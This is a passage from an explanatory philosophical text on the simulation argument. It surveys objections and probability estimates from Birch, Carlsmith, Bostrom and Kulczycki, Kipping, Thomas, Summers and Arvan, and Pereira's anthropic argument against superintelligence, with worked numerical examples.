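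Birch illustrates this by changing the DNA example. You hear that 60 per cent of people carry the sequence, but only non-carriers can rely on what they hear. To work out what you should now believe, suppose that every whole percentage from 1 to 100 was equally likely before you heard this.

| What carriers hear | Your chance of being a carrier, once you have heard "60 per cent" |
|---|---|
| A random percentage | 56% |
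| Always "60 per cent" | 99% |
| Never "60 per cent" | 0% |

The answer depends on what carriers hear, just as the simulation argument depends on what simulators show simulated people about computers. Birch sees no reason to expect simulators to be honest. They could give one observer the impression of powerful computers without simulating any, so the machines we observe don't show that the simulators have at least as much computing power. A simulated person can safely infer only that at least one civilisation was able to run at least one simulation.

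The objection is weaker against ancestor simulations than against simulations in general. Simulators who want to recreate their own past have a reason to copy the physics of their own world. If they do, the evidence about computing is as good inside the simulation as outside it. But Birch is right that this requires an additional premise, that most simulated people with evidence like ours live in faithful reconstructions rather than invented worlds.

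### Arguing from your own picture of the world, or from similar worlds

Joseph Carlsmith, who estimated the brain's computing power, distinguishes two arguments that are easy to confuse. In one, you start from your picture of everything that exists, including the simulations you believe your descendants will run, and find that you can't tell where in that picture you are.

Carlsmith thinks this argument fails because you can usually locate yourself on your own map. He can see a particular set of books on his shelf. Future historians won't know exactly which books they were, so on his map no simulated person will see that shelf. Similarly, if a world government ensured that all future simulated people would be squid-like creatures with tentacles, you could look at your arms and conclude that you weren't one of them. You would be unable to locate yourself only if the map contained exact copies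 of your experience.

Pointing at a bookshelf still seems like a cheat. The other argument shows why by starting from what you should have believed before you had any evidence. Suppose you learned then that there would be one original history and nine imperfect simulations of it, and that a certain bookshelf would appear in one of the ten. Nothing about the books suggests which, so you should treat the ten possibilities as equally likely. Seeing the shelf later gives you no reason to change that. Within worlds of this kind, the chance that you are in the original is 10 per cent.

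This argument is better, and it partly answers Birch's complaint by giving a reason to keep believing in a world with many simulations while doubting your own place in it. But it also applies to the squids. Before any evidence, a world where humans simulate squids seems about as likely as one where some other creature simulates humans and misleads them into expecting to simulate squids. The argument also requires a judgement about which worlds are similar enough to deserve similar credence, so it has the same problem as the cube factory example.

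Carlsmith also worries that large numbers can overwhelm any evidence. Suppose science showed that simulations were almost certainly impossible. There might still be a world where somebody runs a trillion simulations of people who discover exactly that. Even if this world is a million times less plausible than the ordinary one, it contains a trillion times as many people with your evidence. If every one of them counts, you are a million times more likely to be in that world than in the ordinary one. One can avoid this by not letting the number of people in a world affect how likely that world is. The published probabilities differ mainly because they rest on different choices of this kind.

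### Where the probabilities come from

Bostrom's formula for the fraction of people who are simulated had a gap, which Bostrom and Kulczycki patched in 2011. The resulting error can be much larger than in the example given earlier. Suppose 99 civilisations, each of 100 billion people, become posthuman and run 1,000 simulations apiece, while one civilisation of a billion billion people never does either. The formula gives 99.9 per cent as the simulated share, but the true figure is about 1 per cent.

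Their first patch rules this out by limiting the difference in population to a factor of a million. Suppose each civilisation that runs simulations runs a trillion. Under that limit, for even 1 per cent of people to be unsimulated, there must be at least 10,000 civilisations that don't run simulations for each one that does. If 100 or more of those 10,000 are posthuman, fewer than 1 per cent of posthuman civilisations run simulations, and the second alternative is true. If fewer than 100 are posthuman, about 99 per cent of all civilisations never became posthuman, and the first alternative is true.

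The second patch, which compares people at the same point in history, works only if we have no other evidence that we are unsimulated. Bostrom and Kulczycki give a hypothetical example of such evidence. If we knew that all simulators built their simulations within a year of their first one-megahertz processor, and soon shut down any simulated civilisation that failed to do the same, we would have evidence that we are not in a simulation, because we have had such processors for decades without building any simulations. Bostrom and Kulczycki know of no actual fact like this.

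A correct fraction still doesn't give a probability, because nobody knows whether the simulations exist. In *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument* (2020), the astronomer David Kipping gives equal credence to two hypotheses, that nobody runs such simulations and that somebody does. If somebody runs *N* of them alongside one original, the probability of being simulated is

½ × *N* ÷ (*N* + 1).

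In Kipping's calculation, the probability that we are simulated is 25 per cent with one simulation and 45 per cent with nine, and it stays below 50 per cent however many there are. This limit comes from giving the hypothesis that simulations are made an initial probability of one half. Kipping combines Bostrom's first two alternatives into one hypothesis, whereas dividing the probability equally among all three gives Bostrom's figure of one third. Neither division is based on evidence about civilisations.

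Thomas (2023) goes much further and argues that he is far more likely to be simulated than not. A numerical example illustrates the reasoning behind such a conclusion. Suppose that, assuming you are unsimulated, you have 1 per cent credence that humanity will run a million ancestor simulations and 99 per cent that nobody will run any. In a world with a million simulations, you are a million times more likely to be simulated than unsimulated. The possibility that you are simulated in such a world therefore gets a million times the weight of your 1 per cent, which makes the overall chance that you are simulated about 99.99 per cent.

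Carlsmith objects that this argument applies the indifference principle inconsistently. The principle implies that you are very unlikely to be an original person in a world full of simulations, so you shouldn't keep that possibility at 1 per cent and scale up the other probabilities to match. You could instead keep 1 per cent on worlds with many simulations and assign nearly all of that 1 per cent to being simulated.

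| How credence is divided | Chance of being simulated, if *N* is huge |
|---|---|
| Equally among Bostrom's three alternatives | 33% |
| Equally between simulations and no simulations (Kipping) | just under 50% |
| 1% on a world with a million simulations, kept at 1% | 1% |
| The same 1%, with each simulated person adding weight (the reasoning behind Thomas's conclusion) | 99.99% |

All four rows use the indifference principle, and they differ only in how they divide credence among possible worlds. People who divide it by judgment tend to give moderate figures. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* cites Bostrom's 20 per cent from 2005 and Chalmers's 25 per cent from 2022.

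In *Probability and Consequences of Living Inside a Computer Simulation* (2021), the computer scientists Alexandre Bibeau-Delisle and Gilles Brassard estimate the probability that we are simulated. Their equation is modelled on Drake's, which estimates the number of civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying uncertain factors. After putting loose bounds on some of the terms, they conclude that the probability is unlikely to be as high as earlier writers had reported, especially if simulations contain further simulations. Nesting adds fewer simulated minds than it might seem to, because every level draws on the same original computers. If each level uses a tenth of its computing power to run the next, all the levels together use only a ninth of the original supply.

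Kipping finds that humanity's first successful ancestor simulation would make it very probable that we are simulated, because it would rule out the possibility that nobody runs such simulations. Bostrom had earlier reached the same conclusion. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* casts doubt on this, because success would also rule out the possibility that we are in a simulation whose makers lack the computing power or the willingness to allow simulations inside it.

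### If only brains in vats could be simulated

All these figures depend on the assumption that simulated people are conscious. In *Two New Doubts About Simulation Arguments*, Summers and Arvan (2021) use two theories of consciousness to question this. *Panpsychism* holds that consciousness, or something it is made of, is a basic property of matter, like mass or charge. *Panqualityism* holds that qualities such as greenness exist in physical things themselves, whether or not anyone experiences them. If either theory is true, a digital program may copy a brain's structure without having any of the qualities that make up experience. The only people in simulations might then be living brains connected to a computer, as in *The Matrix*.

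Summers and Arvan first object that posthumans would seldom connect brains to simulated lives like ours. People mostly use virtual worlds for adventure and fantasy, which most human lives don't provide, and a player can leave a dull game. They add that a civilisation would probably have to improve morally to survive that long, which makes mass enslavement in simulations unlikely. They call the resulting probability "immeasurably small".

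Their argument doesn't support a claim that strong. Summers and Arvan admit that they can't say how likely either theory of consciousness is, so their argument can at most reduce the probability that we are simulated. Someone who starts at 33 per cent and thinks there is an even chance that programs can't be conscious should go down to about 17 per cent. Summers and Arvan also emphasise evidence that the brain works in continuous quantities rather than digital ones. But a digital machine can approximate a continuous quantity as closely as needed, so their argument depends mostly on the two theories.

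Summers and Arvan also doubt Chalmers's claim that most of our ordinary beliefs would still be true in a simulation. They argue that a brain in a vat might be surrounded by programs that feel nothing, and would then be wrong about other people's pain and perhaps about its duties to them. Chalmers would be right that "the grass is green" is true of the simulation's structure, but the sentence would be false if it means that the grass has the quality we see.

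A simulation with one conscious inhabitant also adds very little to the number of simulated people. Bostrom calculates that most simulated people would live in such simulations only if these outnumbered full ancestor simulations by about 100 billion to one.

### Typicality as an argument against superintelligence

Reasoning from what a typical observer would experience can also count against the singularity. Pereira (2017), in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, starts from the rule that you should reason as if you were a random sample from all observers. Animals vastly outnumber people, which is a problem for this rule, so Pereira weights each mind by how much conscious experience it has. A human then counts for much more than a mouse.

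But a superintelligent AI would then count for much more than a human. If civilisations often built such machines, most of the experience in the history of the universe would be theirs, and you would be very unlikely to find yourself human. Pereira concludes that superintelligence will probably not come to dominate, and so is less likely to appear at all. The argument doesn't show what would prevent it, which could be extinction or the difficulty of the engineering.

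Suppose you think there is a 50 per cent chance that superintelligence will come to dominate, and that it would then have 999 of every 1,000 units of experience. Under Pereira's rule, being human lowers that chance to 0.1 per cent, without any evidence about AI.

Pereira needs the strong premise that Bostrom was careful to avoid, since we already know that we are humans and not superintelligent machines. The weighting by size of mind is also doubtful, because humans aren't typical by a plain count, and Pereira then introduces the weighting to make them typical. Pereira suggests that Φ, the quantity from integrated information theory, might measure the size of a mind. But on that theory an ordinary computer probably has almost no consciousness, however intelligent its programs are. Superintelligence on such hardware could dominate the world without making human experience any less typical.

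The result also depends on how the number of observers affects the likelihood of a world. The calculation that gave 99.99 per cent weighted each world by the number of people in it who have evidence like yours. Superintelligence doesn't change that number, so under the same weighting its probability stays at 50 per cent. It is inconsistent to use this method to show that we are simulated and then drop it to show that superintelligence won't come.

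Pereira considers the possibility that superintelligent machines exist but humans are still typical, because the machines use much of their computing power to simulate minds like ours. He thinks this unlikely, because no computer can simulate its own universe in full detail and in real time. But Bostrom's simulators need to copy only the brains faithfully. Someone who accepts Pereira's rule but still expects superintelligence therefore has a reason to think that it will simulate human minds, and that we are in one of those simulations.
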